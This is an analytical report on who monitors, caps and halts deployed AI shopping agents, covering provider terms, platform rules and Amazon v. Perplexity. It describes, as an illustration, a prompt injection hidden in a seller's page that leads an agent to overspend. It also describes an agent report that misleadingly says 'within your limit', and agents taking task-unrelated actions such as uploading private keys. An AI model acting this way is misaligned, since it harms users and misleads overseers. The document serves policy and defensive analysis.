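# Dividing the oversight of deployed AI agents among model providers, platforms and users

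## Who is involved, and what can each of them see, limit and stop?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, browsers or accounts. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) gives the example of planning a trip, where a chatbot drafts an itinerary and waits for the next message, while an agent can go through the booking sites, compare prices and pay with a stored card. Since early 2025, Amazon, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Perplexity, Meta and Microsoft have built agents into their browsers and apps. These agents do much of their work on websites that neither the agent's maker nor the user owns, so several companies may each handle part of a single action.

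Researchers do not agree on where ordinary software ends and an agent begins. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products as of 31 December 2025, required each product to work with little supervision, break a broad aim into steps, change things in the world as well as talk about them, and cope with vague instructions and unfamiliar tasks. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes agents from the user's side. The user sets the goal, and the agent picks the means and may change them along the way. A user who asks an agent to buy a printer therefore leaves the choice of seller largely to the agent.

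### The parties and their tasks

The *model provider* is the company that trains the AI model and offers it, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The *agent developer* adds the tools, memory and permissions that turn the model into a product. A *deployer* is a business or other organization that puts an agent to work under its own authority, such as a retailer whose agent answers complaints. The *user* gives the agent its task and access to accounts. When a business runs the agent, the deployer fills this role. The *platform* is a website or online service, owned by someone else, on which the agent acts. An *affected third party* is a person whom an agent harms and who has no contract with anyone who made or ran it, such as a shopkeeper whose website becomes very slow because of an agent's requests.

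One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI trains models, builds the ChatGPT product that browses with them, and runs the computers where some of that browsing happens. Amazon owns a marketplace and makes a shopping agent. Its "Buy for Me" feature of April 2025 bought goods from competing websites without the shopper leaving the Amazon app. Amazon folded the feature into a product called Alexa for Shopping in May 2026, according to Genasci Smith and colleagues. Amazon is therefore the platform when an outside agent shops on its marketplace, and the agent developer when its own agent shops elsewhere.

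In December 2023, OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* divided responsibility among the model developer, the system deployer and the user. It gave the example of an agent making an unwanted purchase. The deployer could have required explicit approval before the agent acted, and the user could have declined to give it purchasing authority. In June 2026, *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, still named model developers, deployers and users as the parties who share responsibility for securing agents. Neither split includes the platform. That is a large omission for an agent that shops on a marketplace, because the marketplace is often the last party able to refuse the order.

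Oversight consists of three tasks: *monitoring* an agent (watching what it does), *capping* it (limiting what it may do) and *halting* it (stopping it). Three of the seven practices that Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues recommended in their OpenAI paper are close equivalents: automatic monitoring, constraints on the agent's "action-space", and interruptibility. A cap works even when nobody is watching, but whoever sets it has to foresee the mistake. Somebody who notices an unforeseen mistake in time can still halt the agent.

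### The legal vocabulary

Contracts set some of the rules for agents. A *usage policy* is a model provider's rules on what its customers may do with its models. *Platform terms* are the contract between a platform and its account holders, including any rules for agents. Users don't write contracts and rely instead on *user controls*, the settings through which they approve, limit, review or stop an agent's actions. A contract may also contain an *indemnity*, a promise by one party to cover another's losses or legal costs from a certain kind of claim. If an agent developer has indemnified its model provider against fraud claims and a defrauded buyer sues the provider, the developer pays the resulting costs.

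A *liability allocation* is any rule, set by law or contract, on who pays for a harm and in what share. Under *negligence*, a party pays for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Under *strict liability*, it pays whether or not it took care. Under *vicarious liability*, one party pays for another's wrong because of the relationship between them, typically an employer for what an employee does at work. Vicarious liability is hard to apply to software because it presupposes that a second person did the wrong. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, called Perplexity's shopping assistant "a tool, not a person" for the purposes of an anti-hacking statute. McCarthy (2026) notes in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions under other law.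 In the economics of law, the *least-cost avoider* is the party that could have prevented a harm at the lowest cost.

### The $1,000 printer order

Suppose a user tells a shopping agent to buy one printer on a marketplace for at most $300. The agent reads misleading text on a seller's page and orders four printers at $250 each. The seller is a fraud who never ships them, and the user loses $1,000. The text might be a plain lie about the offer, or it might be an instruction hidden in the page for any agent that reads it, which security researchers call *prompt injection*. In either case, a $300 cap on the price per item would have allowed the order, and only a cap on the quantity or the total would have stopped it.

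The user types the instruction into the agent developer's app. The user and the developer's software now have the two most important details, one printer and $300. The marketplace does not have them, and an ordinary checkout will not pass them on.

In a model call, the developer's software sends the model the request, the contents of the current page and a list of available tools. The model returns only text and tool instructions. Burgess (2026) emphasizes in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* that the software around the model determines whether to carry out its suggestion, however bad the suggestion is. The software then sends the result back to the model, and the loop starts again.

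*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a provider logs the input, output, time, session and account of every call to the model. The provider does not see the agent's outside actions, the machine the agent runs on, or anything the developer's software removes or rewrites before calling the model. Since the model keeps no memory between calls, the software has to resend whatever history the next decision needs, so a single entry in the provider's log may well contain both the $300 limit and the order for four.

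A model provider that also builds the agent can see much more than one that only sells access to a model. When Anthropic studied how customers use agents through its public API, which other companies' software uses to call its models, it analysed tool calls one at a time and could not reconstruct how they combined into longer sequences. It could, however, link requests across sessions for Claude Code, its own coding agent.

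**Browser action.** The agent's software sets the quantity to four and clicks through the checkout. The user might watch the screen, but more often sees the result and the agent's own log. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a log can leave things out because its smallest unit is one action. If the agent runs a helper script that reads the user's private keys and uploads them, the log contains that one command but not the files the script opened or the servers it contacted.

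Bühler and colleagues instead ran an agent inside an isolated machine and recorded its system calls and network traffic from outside. They gave it 77 tasks, three times each, with three different models. Among the tasks where all three runs passed the tests, the agent had done something unrelated to the task in 18% of cases. Those were benchmark tasks, many involving scripts and files, so the percentage does not apply to shopping. A log kept by a shopping agent itself still has the same weakness, however. A closing message such as "printer ordered at $250, within your limit" would be accurate about the unit price but hide the loss.

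**Platform request.** The browser sends the order to the marketplace with a cookie, a string of characters that identifies the signed-in customer. The marketplace then has the account, address, quantity and price. It is also the only party with records of how long the seller has traded, how many buyers complained and whether earlier parcels arrived. But it doesn't have the instruction, so an order for four printers looks like one from a small office.

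The marketplace may not be able to tell that an agent placed the order. Amazon alleged that it could not distinguish the activity of Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent, from a human customer's, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) adds that Perplexity had declined to use a user-agent string (the text a browser sends to identify itself to a website) that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues indexed, seven published stable user-agent strings and network addresses that a website could check, while six used strings resembling those of the Chrome browser and connected from home or local addresses.

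The marketplace charges the stored card. The card issuer sees the merchant, the amount and the customer's past spending. A $1,000 charge from a familiar marketplace may not look unusual, and the issuer can't check it against a limit it never received.

Reed and colleagues conclude that no single actor in the chain has a complete picture. This is true of the fraud, because no actor sees both the user's instruction and the seller's record. But it understates what the agent developer could see of the excess quantity. The developer's software had the $300 limit and the contents of the basket at the same time, and comparing $1,000 with $300 requires no knowledge of the seller. The loss therefore has two causes, and a different party was well placed to catch each.

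### Where the agent runs

How much each party can see and stop also depends on whose computer the agent uses. In one common arrangement, the agent works inside the user's own browser while the model runs elsewhere. Perplexity's browser, Comet, is the best documented case because Amazon took the company to court over it. *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed in support of Perplexity by the Electronic Frontier Foundation and four other organisations, uses the court record to describe three parts: a browser on the user's computer, an assistant inside it, and AI systems on Perplexity's servers. Only the browser communicates with Amazon. The password and login cookie stay on the user's device, while the user's instructions and information about the page go to Perplexity.

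The brief is partisan, but the Ninth Circuit described the flow similarly. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court's description, in which the assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate Amazon.com. Perplexity could therefore stop the assistant by not sending instructions. The user can close the browser. Amazon is in the weakest position because the traffic comes from the customer's own machine with the customer's own cookie. This makes it hard for Amazon to block the agent without also blocking the customer.

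The Ninth Circuit held that the user, and probably not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's computers. The JOLT Digest observes that this ruling made the location from which the agent communicates the legal test for who accesses a computer.

The developer of an agent that works in the user's browser may not have a full record of what the agent does. OpenAI's Codex agent, for example, can work in the user's signed-in Chrome browser through an extension. According to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* documentation, the company stores no separate complete record of the agent's actions there, but it keeps what enters the agent's working context, such as page text, screenshots and tool calls. By default, Codex asks before using each new website, but the user can turn this off.

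An agent can also run in a browser on the developer's servers, like the current product described in OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. The browser keeps its cookies and logins separate from those on the user's device, and it continues working after the user closes the computer or turns off the phone. The developer is in the strongest position of any party because it runs both the browser and the model and can stop both. OpenAI designed ChatGPT to ask for confirmation before it makes a payment or does something else that is hard to undo. In the printer case, this would give the user one clear chance to notice the number four.

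A cloud browser runs on a company's servers, so the user does not automatically see what the agent is doing. The user can take over the remote browser or follow its progress in the conversation, but the product's main appeal is that they don't have to. For its earlier ChatGPT agent, since discontinued, OpenAI kept screenshots until the user deleted the conversation, but the compliance logs it offered to business customers recorded only the conversation and not the individual actions. Websites gain slightly more control, because traffic from a company's servers is easier to recognise than traffic from a customer's laptop, and OpenAI acknowledges that each website decides whether to let the cloud browser in.

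Products do not always fit these categories. With Claude in Chrome, some sessions run in the cloud while Claude works in a browser on the user's machine, and Anthropic's *Using Claude in Chrome safely* notes that the desktop app must stay open and connected for some of those tasks. OpenAI sells a cloud browser, a Chrome extension and a browser inside its desktop app, where the user and ChatGPT can see the same page. ChatGPT selects the cloud browser itself when a task seems to call for it, so a user may move from a browser they can watch to one they cannot without choosing to.

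In the last arrangement, there is no model provider. Some developers publish their models for download, and anyone with suitable hardware can run one with open-source agent software. No outside company then receives the prompts or can cut off the model, and the developer cannot recall copies that have been downloaded. In the printer case, only the user, the marketplace and the card issuer would be able to intervene. If the user were asleep, only the marketplace and the issuer could.

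An agent built on open-source software can still be subject to a vendor's oversight. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, can call a model that a commercial provider hosts. Even a downloadable model often runs on a hosting company's servers. Chocron and colleagues count such hosts, including OpenRouter and Fireworks AI, as vendors in the same position as OpenAI or Anthropic, because the host can log calls to the model and close the account they pass through. Only agents whose operators run the model on their own machines avoid this oversight entirely. Such agents were rare among widely used products at the end of 2025, when almost all the agents in the index relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models.

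### What it means to halt an agent

"Stopping the agent" can refer to at least five different acts, which different parties perform and which leave different things behind. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) distinguishes measures inside the agent's own architecture, in the infrastructure that connects agents, and in the user interface. It places the control for interrupting an agent in the user interface. Most people have this kind of stop in mind, but not every product offers it. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop the agent in 20 of the 30 products they studied. Four others had no documented way to do so even though they ran on their own, and some business products could only stop every agent at once.

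*Ending the session* stops the agent from choosing further steps but does not cancel an order that the marketplace has already accepted. It may also leave logins in place. In ChatGPT's cloud browser, for example, a sign-in remains available for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it. Closing the laptop does not end a cloud session.

A model provider can go further and *cut off access to the model*. Chocron and colleagues list responses ranging from a warning through throttling to suspension and termination. Cutting off access leaves the agent's software, logins and stored card in place, and the agent may be able to carry on with a competitor's model, since nine of the indexed products let users choose among several providers. It can also affect far too many people, because suspending an agent developer's account could disable the agent for everyone who uses it. The provider also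 has to find the right account first, and a marketplace that detects a fraudulent order has nothing in its own records that identifies the provider, session or account behind the agent.

*Revoking a credential* means taking away the agent's access to one service. The user can change the password or remove the card, and the marketplace can sign out every open session. The agent keeps running and can still use every other website where it has logged in.

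The marketplace can *suspend an account*, either the buyer's or the seller's. Suspending the buyer's account prevents the purchase of a fifth printer there, but it may also lock the user out of the page with the cancel button, and it doesn't limit what the agent does on other sites. Suspending the seller's account protects the next buyer but doesn't restrict the agent.

*Reversing the payment* is the only one of the five that gets the money back, where the card issuer's rules allow it. It does not affect the agent, which could try to buy the printer again if it is still running with an unfinished task and a working card.

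Only the reversal can save the $1,000 after the marketplace takes payment. Every other measure has to come before then, and an agent may need only minutes to get from the seller's page to the end of the checkout. For a single purchase, a cap on the total or a forced pause before payment is more useful than any of the later stops. Halting matters more when an agent acts repeatedly, for example by posting messages or placing weekly orders. The table gives each party's position when a commercial provider hosts the model. If the user ran a downloaded model instead, the provider's row would be empty.

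| Party | Monitor | Cap | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| User (or deployer) | Own instruction; the agent's report; the live screen, if watching | Budget, permitted websites, approval before payment | End the session, change the password, remove the card |
| Agent developer | Instruction, page content and actions that reach its software | Limits on totals and quantities; forced confirmation | End sessions; withdraw the product |
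| Model provider | Prompts and tool calls, by account | Model refusals; limits on the rate of use | Suspend the account's access to the model |
| Platform | Account, order and seller's history, without the instruction | Order limits; checks on sellers | Cancel the order, end logins, suspend buyer or seller |
| Card issuer | Merchant, amount, past spending | Card limit; refusal of a charge | Block the card; reverse some payments |
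| Affected third party | The harm alone | Little or nothing | Complain to a party that can act |

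## What do model providers undertake, and what do their terms leave to users?

The contracts for the main AI agents make users responsible for what the agents do, while the providers keep the power to stop the agents. Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXSI (the company behind the Grok assistant) all revised their rules in October and November 2026, and all three now have clauses about agents. None of the providers promises in those clauses to monitor, limit or stop a user's agent.

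### Who answers for an agent's actions

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November 2026. Most of it bans particular uses, such as fraud and surveillance. A two-sentence clause on agents requires them to comply with the rest of the policy and makes users responsible for ensuring that the agents they "build or deploy" do so, including when the agents act through tools, browsers or connected systems.

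In Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, "user" has an unusually wide meaning. It covers anyone who submits input to the company's products, including people who chat with Claude, businesses that build on it and those businesses' own customers. If a start-up builds the shopping agent from the printer example on Claude, the start-up and the shopper are both users. Both are responsible, because the start-up built the agent and the shopper arguably deployed it, and Anthropic doesn't divide the responsibility between them.

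OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, are more specific. Section 14 covers "dots", which can act, communicate and make purchases for a user, and related agentic features. The user decides what access, authority and instructions a dot gets, and is responsible for what it does and shares. The user must also provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing the dot's actions and messages. For purchases, the user must give suitable guidance, monitor their accounts and promptly report any errors to the bank or payment provider.

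The user in the printer case did give the agent guidance to buy one printer for at most $300, but that would not help them under section 14. Their responsibility for transactions is separate from their duty to oversee the agent, and it applies even if they oversaw the agent properly. OpenAI also directs the user to the bank, rather than to OpenAI, to get a mistake corrected.

SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), dated 27 October, leave the most to users. They define "Agentic Actions" as anything Grok does autonomously on a user's behalf, including browsing, sending messages and dealing with banks. The user takes on all the resulting costs and liabilities, and SpaceXSI makes no claim that the actions will be accurate, safe or legal. One sentence makes the user liable for Agentic Actions "you direct", so a user whose agent bought something because of an instruction hidden in a seller's page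 could argue that they never directed the purchase. That argument might well fail, because another sentence makes the user responsible for Agentic Actions without that qualification.

Grok also works inside the social network X, where X's own terms apply instead. Users have been responsible since 9 October for their use of the service, "including features that perform autonomous actions on your behalf", according to X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026).

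People can also build bots with SpaceXSI's tools and share them. SpaceXSI's *Third-party bot terms* make the creator solely responsible for the bot's agentic actions, but anyone who uses the bot also agrees to the main terms, which make the user responsible for those actions. If a shared bot buys the wrong thing, its creator and its user can each point to a clause that makes the other responsible, and SpaceXSI has disclaimed responsibility to both. The *Grok Bot Terms* of Cursor, a company affiliated with SpaceXSI, similarly make the customer the "caller of record" for any phone call the bot makes and require the customer to make sure that the call is legal.

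### Monitoring

Anthropic tells its customers that a Safeguards Team carries out "detection and monitoring" to enforce the policy, but it doesn't commit to reviewing any particular share of agent sessions, noticing a problem within a set time or warning a website that a customer's agent is causing trouble. It makes one firm promise to inform outsiders, which doesn't cover fraud. When it detects child sexual abuse material, or a child at imminent risk of abuse, it "will report" its findings to the authorities.

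SpaceXSI reserves the right to analyse how people use Grok with automated systems, and its staff may review conversations to investigate misuse. Its consumer terms nevertheless make the user "solely responsible" for the effects of using the service, including for having suitable safeguards, testing and monitoring. A company with a security department might manage this, but it is much harder to see how an individual consumer would test Grok before asking it to buy a printer.

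OpenAI is the most explicit about having no duty to review outside software. ChatGPT can connect to outside services through apps, for example to request a restaurant reservation, and OpenAI "may (but will have no obligation to)" review, refuse or remove the applications behind these apps. It warns users, in capital letters, not to enable an app unless they know and trust the underlying application and have read its terms and privacy policy. This leaves thousands of people to review the same app separately, with less information than OpenAI has, when one careful review by OpenAI could protect them all. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms*, which apply to business customers, similarly disclaim responsibility for features that outside companies supply through Anthropic's services.

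Providers also ask users to check the agent's work. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), effective from 8 October 2025, warn that Claude's actions may not operate as the user intended, and tell the user not to rely on any output or action without independently confirming its accuracy. This advice is sensible for an answer, which a reader can check before using it, but works less well for an action. The marketplace may already have charged the card by the time the user can confirm that the agent ordered the right number of printers.

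### Capping, and the stricter rules for machines

The *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), Anthropic's latest revision, introduced much stricter rules for agents that control physical equipment. The company explained that Claude had taken on longer and more independent work over the previous year. The rules apply when hazardous hardware, such as a vehicle or a factory press, acts on Claude's output without human approval. A qualified person must be able to observe the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state when that person intervenes or when it loses its connection to Anthropic. The equipment itself, or a controller independent of the model, must enforce any limits on speed, force, temperature and the like.

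Anthropic requires human review and disclosure in 11 areas, including credit, housing and employment. If an agent rejects job applicants through a recruitment site, for example, a qualified person must review the rejections. These requirements do not cover an agent that does ordinary shopping on a website.

If the machine rules did apply to the printer order, someone would have to be able to watch the session and end it, which would rule out an agent that shops while its user sleeps. An agent that lost its connection to the model would also have to leave the basket unpaid. Most agents would do this anyway because they need the model to choose each step, but a weekly order that the agent had already set up with the marketplace would continue.

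The rule on independent limits would help the most. The user's $300 limit is only text in the model's input, and the model can misread it or follow a hidden instruction instead. A payment card with a $300 limit would block the $1,000 charge regardless of the model's output. A few lines of code would also block it by comparing the total with $300 before the agent pays.

There are good reasons to be stricter with machines than with shopping agents. A bank can sometimes return a payment, but nobody can undo a crushed hand, and requiring a person to supervise every small order would make a shopping agent pointless. But Anthropic's machine rules already address this problem by exempting some uses. They exempt household devices that stay within their built-in safety limits when the worst possible outcome is discomfort or inconvenience, and commands that a qualified person reviews before the equipment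 carries them out. A similar rule for websites could exempt cheap, returnable goods and any order the user approves at checkout, but still cover large payments that nobody approved. Anthropic also lists prompt injection among the risks to assess before connecting a model to hardware, and an agent that reads strangers' web pages faces the same risk.

Some terms ban a whole category of task. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid people to rely on Claude's actions to buy or sell securities. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) banned using its earlier ChatGPT agent for automated stock trading, or for automated decisions about matters such as credit and housing without human involvement. Users can break these rules by accident, so a control built into the software is more dependable, such as the confirmation that ChatGPT requires before it makes a payment. But section 14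 does not promise that a dot will ask for confirmation, so OpenAI could presumably remove that step without breaching the section.

### Halting

Providers give themselves broad powers to stop people from using their services. Anthropic can warn a customer, or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access, if it only suspects a violation. Under its consumer terms it can also suspend the service without notice, and it accepts no liability for doing so. SpaceXSI can suspend an account without notice if it decides that the person's use could harm the company, its users "or anyone else". It also reserves a narrower right to disable Agentic Actions that break its rules, so it could stop an agent from acting without closing the user's whole account.

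Because these clauses use the word "may", a provider that receives clear evidence that an agent is defrauding people and does nothing breaks none of them. The table separates the powers the three companies reserve from the undertakings they give. European consumers get somewhat more from SpaceXSI than the table shows.

| Provider | What the user must do | What the provider may do | What the provider undertakes |
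|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ensure that agents comply with the policy; control hazardous machines | Block outputs; warn, throttle, limit, suspend or terminate | Report child sexual abuse material and imminent risks to children |
| OpenAI | Set limits, review actions, monitor accounts, raise payment errors | Review, refuse or remove apps | Cover some intellectual property claims against business customers |
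| SpaceXSI | Arrange safeguards, testing and monitoring; bear the cost of Agentic Actions | Review use, disable Agentic Actions, suspend accounts | Nothing specific to agents |

In section 14, OpenAI doesn't mention stopping a dot, although suitable oversight presumably includes it. Users can stop an agent only if the product has a working stop control, and some products in the 2025 AI Agent Index had none documented. How well people can supervise an agent with such controls is a separate problem.

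Anthropic's policy also offers websites an indirect way to get an agent stopped. It forbids customers to use Claude to "circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services". In August 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced separate guidance for agents. That guidance, *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, gives examples such as running multiple accounts to get around a platform's safeguards and generating artificial likes or comments. If a marketplace complains that a customer's agent keeps opening new accounts to escape a ban, Anthropic can treat this as a breach of its own contract and suspend the customer without first deciding whether the agent broke the law. By contrast, OpenAI's 2025 guidance banned bypassing restrictions only on OpenAI's own services.

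But the marketplace is not a party to Anthropic's contract, so although it can ask for a suspension, it probably can't insist on one. It also has to work out that the agent runs on Claude. The ban's scope is also unclear. If a website's terms exclude all agents, a person who sends Claude there to compare prices has probably breached those terms, but it is less clear that they have "circumvented" them. On a broad reading, any website could put Claude's users in breach of Anthropic's policy just by banning agents. Anthropic sells a browser agent, so it has a commercial reason to prefer the narrow reading.

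### What the provider pays when something goes wrong

Anthropic's consumer terms exclude liability for damages of every kind, including direct losses. If that exclusion fails, they cap Anthropic's total liability at the greater of $100 and the amount the user paid in the previous six months. SpaceXSI's cap is the greater of $100 and the amount the user has paid, with no six-month window, and it does not apply to wilful misconduct or gross negligence.

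Someone who had paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $120 of the $1,000 printer loss from Anthropic, or $240 from SpaceXSI. A free-plan user could recover at most $100 from either. Few people would sue for such sums, especially since SpaceXSI's users, where the law allows, also give up class actions and agree to bring disputes in one of two Texas counties.

SpaceXSI's terms give European consumers more protection. The company accepts responsibility to them for losses that its breach caused or that were reasonably foreseeable when they signed up. Because SpaceXSI warns that Agentic Actions may contain "hallucinations", it could not easily argue that a mistaken purchase was unforeseeable.

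Most of the indemnities protect the provider. Users of Claude and Grok agree to cover the provider's losses and legal costs from claims connected with their use of the service. If an agent's requests slow a shopkeeper's website to a crawl and the shopkeeper sues Anthropic, Anthropic could try to recover those costs from the person who sent the agent. The terms state no limit on what that person could owe Anthropic, although they cap Anthropic's liability to that person at a few months' fees or $100. Both companies acknowledge that some jurisdictions limit what such contracts can exclude. The shopkeeper's position is different because they never agreed to the terms.

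OpenAI indemnifies its business customers against one type of claim, that the model's output infringes someone's intellectual property. The indemnity would not cover a mistaken purchase or an overloaded website. Even for such claims, it lapses if the customer combined the output with products or services that OpenAI did not provide, which could describe almost any agent working on someone else's website. OpenAI also excludes beta services from its indemnities, and new agent features often start as betas.

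### How much enforcement there is

Anthropic (2025) reported banning 1.1 million accounts from July to December 2024 and receiving 36,000 appeals, of which 1,500 succeeded. For January to June 2025, Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 bans and 35,000 appeals. In the second half of 2025, it banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans.

Fewer than one in 20 appeals against Anthropic's account bans succeeded in either of the two periods with complete figures. Anthropic may rarely ban the wrong account, or it may be hard to persuade. More than nine in ten bans drew no appeal, perhaps because many of the accounts were disposable.

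Anthropic enforces its policy on a large scale, so the monitoring clause has some effect. But the totals don't separate agents from ordinary chats. They also don't show how many bans followed a complaint from a website or how long each account stayed active after the first violation. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company detects violations through its own proactive systems and reports from users.

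### Is it reasonable to leave this to users?

Providers can reasonably argue that the user decides what the agent should do and what it may access, and OpenAI opens section 14 with this point. Only the user knows whether they wanted one printer or four, and whether they have permission to use the card. A provider responsible for every order would have to examine each one, which many users would not want. If the provider paid for all mistakes, users would also have less reason to set a sensible budget.

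But many failures have nothing to do with the user's choices. Users cannot make the model less likely to obey a hidden instruction, and they see only their own sessions. Suppose the fraudulent seller's page fools 400 shopping agents in a day. Each buyer sees one bad order, while the marketplace sees 400 orders that may look like a successful product launch until the complaints arrive. If the agents all use the same provider, its systems have received the page 400 times, along with 400 requests, each for a single printer. The provider could spot the mismatch before anyone else and block the page for all its users.

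A provider can spot patterns across users only if it looks for them, which is easier when it also runs the agent. Anthropic already does this for other purposes. Its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week, which found requests that violated the company's election rules in about 0.002% of conversations, or two in every 100,000. Nobody could have found something so rare by reading one person's chats. An agent's actions on outside websites may be harder to classify than conversations, however.

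The misuse behind Anthropic's October revision is a closer parallel. State media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. A social network can see the fake accounts on its own site, but the model provider may be able to see that one customer is writing for all of them across several sites. The provider can no longer see this if the operator spreads the work across several companies' models or runs a downloaded model.

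The user should choose the task, the budget and the accounts, but the provider is often the first able to notice a fault or an attack that affects many users in the same way. Current terms make the user responsible for those choices and for such faults and attacks. A provider could promise to investigate credible reports of a repeated failure within a stated time without agreeing to pay for every purchase that a user regrets.

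## What do platforms demand of visiting agents, and can they shut them out?

A marketplace usually has no contract with the company whose agent visits it, so it puts its rules for agents in its contract with account holders. Amazon requires agents to identify themselves and leave when told, while eBay bans buying agents it has not approved. Amazon has also sued Perplexity to keep the Comet browser's shopping assistant out of its store. In August 2026 a federal appeals court decided that anti-hacking law probably gives Amazon no claim against Perplexity, but it left Amazon free to enforce its contract against shoppers.

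### The rules

Amazon's Conditions of Use, which apply to every shopper, define an agent as "any software or service that takes autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for a person or organisation. According to PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it*, an agent must identify itself at all times when using Amazon's services, and must stop using them if Amazon asks. The definition covers Comet's assistant, but it is so broad that it arguably also covers a browser extension that tries discount codes at checkout.

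ConductAtlas' *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements* records the clause's technical requirements as of 11 August 2026. An agent must include "Agent/" and its name in the user-agent string of every web request. Amazon's example is "Agent/AmazonAgent". The agent may not disguise itself by copying the speed or pattern of human typing, complete a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to tell people from software), or get around any measure that blocks or limits agents. If asked on a page whether it is a human or a computer, it must answer truthfully. ConductAtlas compared the clause with the terms of 352 platforms and classed it as unique.

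A matching Agent Policy has applied to businesses that sell on Amazon since 4 March 2026, as announced in Amazon's *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026*. PPC Land's *Amazon's new AI agent rules shake up sellers before March 4 deadline* lists three basic duties: a seller's agents must identify themselves as automated, follow the policy and stop when Amazon asks. Amazon has more power over sellers than over shoppers, because a seller who loses their account may lose most of their income, while a shopper can buy elsewhere.

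eBay starts from a ban. Since 20 February 2026 its user agreement has prohibited buying agents that eBay has not approved, and any automated process that places orders without human review. But eBay receives the same click whether a person or an agent presses the button, so it can't easily tell whether anyone reviewed the order. The rule works only if the agent's developer builds in the pause.

Other platforms want the business that agents bring. In September 2026 Shopify, whose software runs many independent online shops, welcomed Muse, Meta's new assistant, which can make purchases. Amazon banned it. Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, described this contrast as the first sign of battle lines over online spending. When a platform admits an agent by agreement, it knows which company to contact if orders go wrong, and it can threaten to withdraw its approval.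 Amazon may eventually admit agents by agreement too. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2025 that the company was "having conversations" with possible outside partners, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*.

Amazon revised its Conditions of Use again around September 2026, bringing back compulsory arbitration for shoppers but announcing no change to the agent rules. A dispute between Amazon and a customer over a forbidden agent would therefore probably go to a private arbitrator, and other shoppers might never learn how the arbitrator interpreted the clause. On 10 November, Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) reported that some retailers accepted shopping agents and others, including Amazon, blocked them.

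### Why an agent might not give its name

A marketplace that knows an order came from an agent can treat it differently. It could ask the customer to confirm any agent's order for more than one printer, or hold back payment to a seller who opened an account last week. If one fraudulent page fooled 400 agents, it could warn their developers. The agent's name alone would not reveal the user's $300 limit or the company whose model the agent uses.

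An agent that identifies itself is also the easiest to block. Amazon doesn't promise to admit agents that follow its rules, and it can exclude one that identifies itself honestly. A developer that complies may therefore lose the Amazon shoppers it built the product for, while a competitor whose agent doesn't identify itself keeps them. Perplexity declined to use an identifying string after Amazon had told the company that its AI products were not welcome in the store.

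A user-agent string is also only text that software writes about itself. A fraudster's agent can copy the string of an ordinary Chrome browser or use the name of a well-known shopping agent. Platforms would need to verify the name, and technical standards for this exist. Amazon's clause mainly identifies the honest agents, which Amazon can then ban.

The contract also binds the wrong person for this rule. The shopper accepted Amazon's terms, but the agent's developer decides what the string contains, and an ordinary shopper may not know it exists. Providers' terms also make the shopper responsible for the agent's actions. Someone who asks Comet to find a printer could break Amazon's contract because of a technical choice Perplexity made.

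Many websites also publish a robots.txt file, a list of the automated visitors they want to keep out. PPC Land reported that Amazon used its file in August 2025 to tell software from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to stay out. The file is only a request, so an agent that ignores it can still load the page.

### How Amazon v. Perplexity began

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. After the release, Comet's assistant shopped there anyway. Amazon repeated its refusal and sent a cease-and-desist letter, which Perplexity called bullying.

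Amazon sued Perplexity in San Francisco on 4 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025), Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping on a real person's behalf. Amazon relied on two laws. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 is a criminal law that prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation and also lets victims sue. California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA) is similar but somewhat broader.

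On 9 March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until a court decides the case. The order required Perplexity to keep Comet's agent out of password-protected Amazon accounts and to delete the data it had collected, according to Search Engine Land's *Court restricts Perplexity’s AI shopping bot from accessing Amazon*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, had suspended the order by 17 March, before it took effect, and Comet's users could keep shopping during the appeal.

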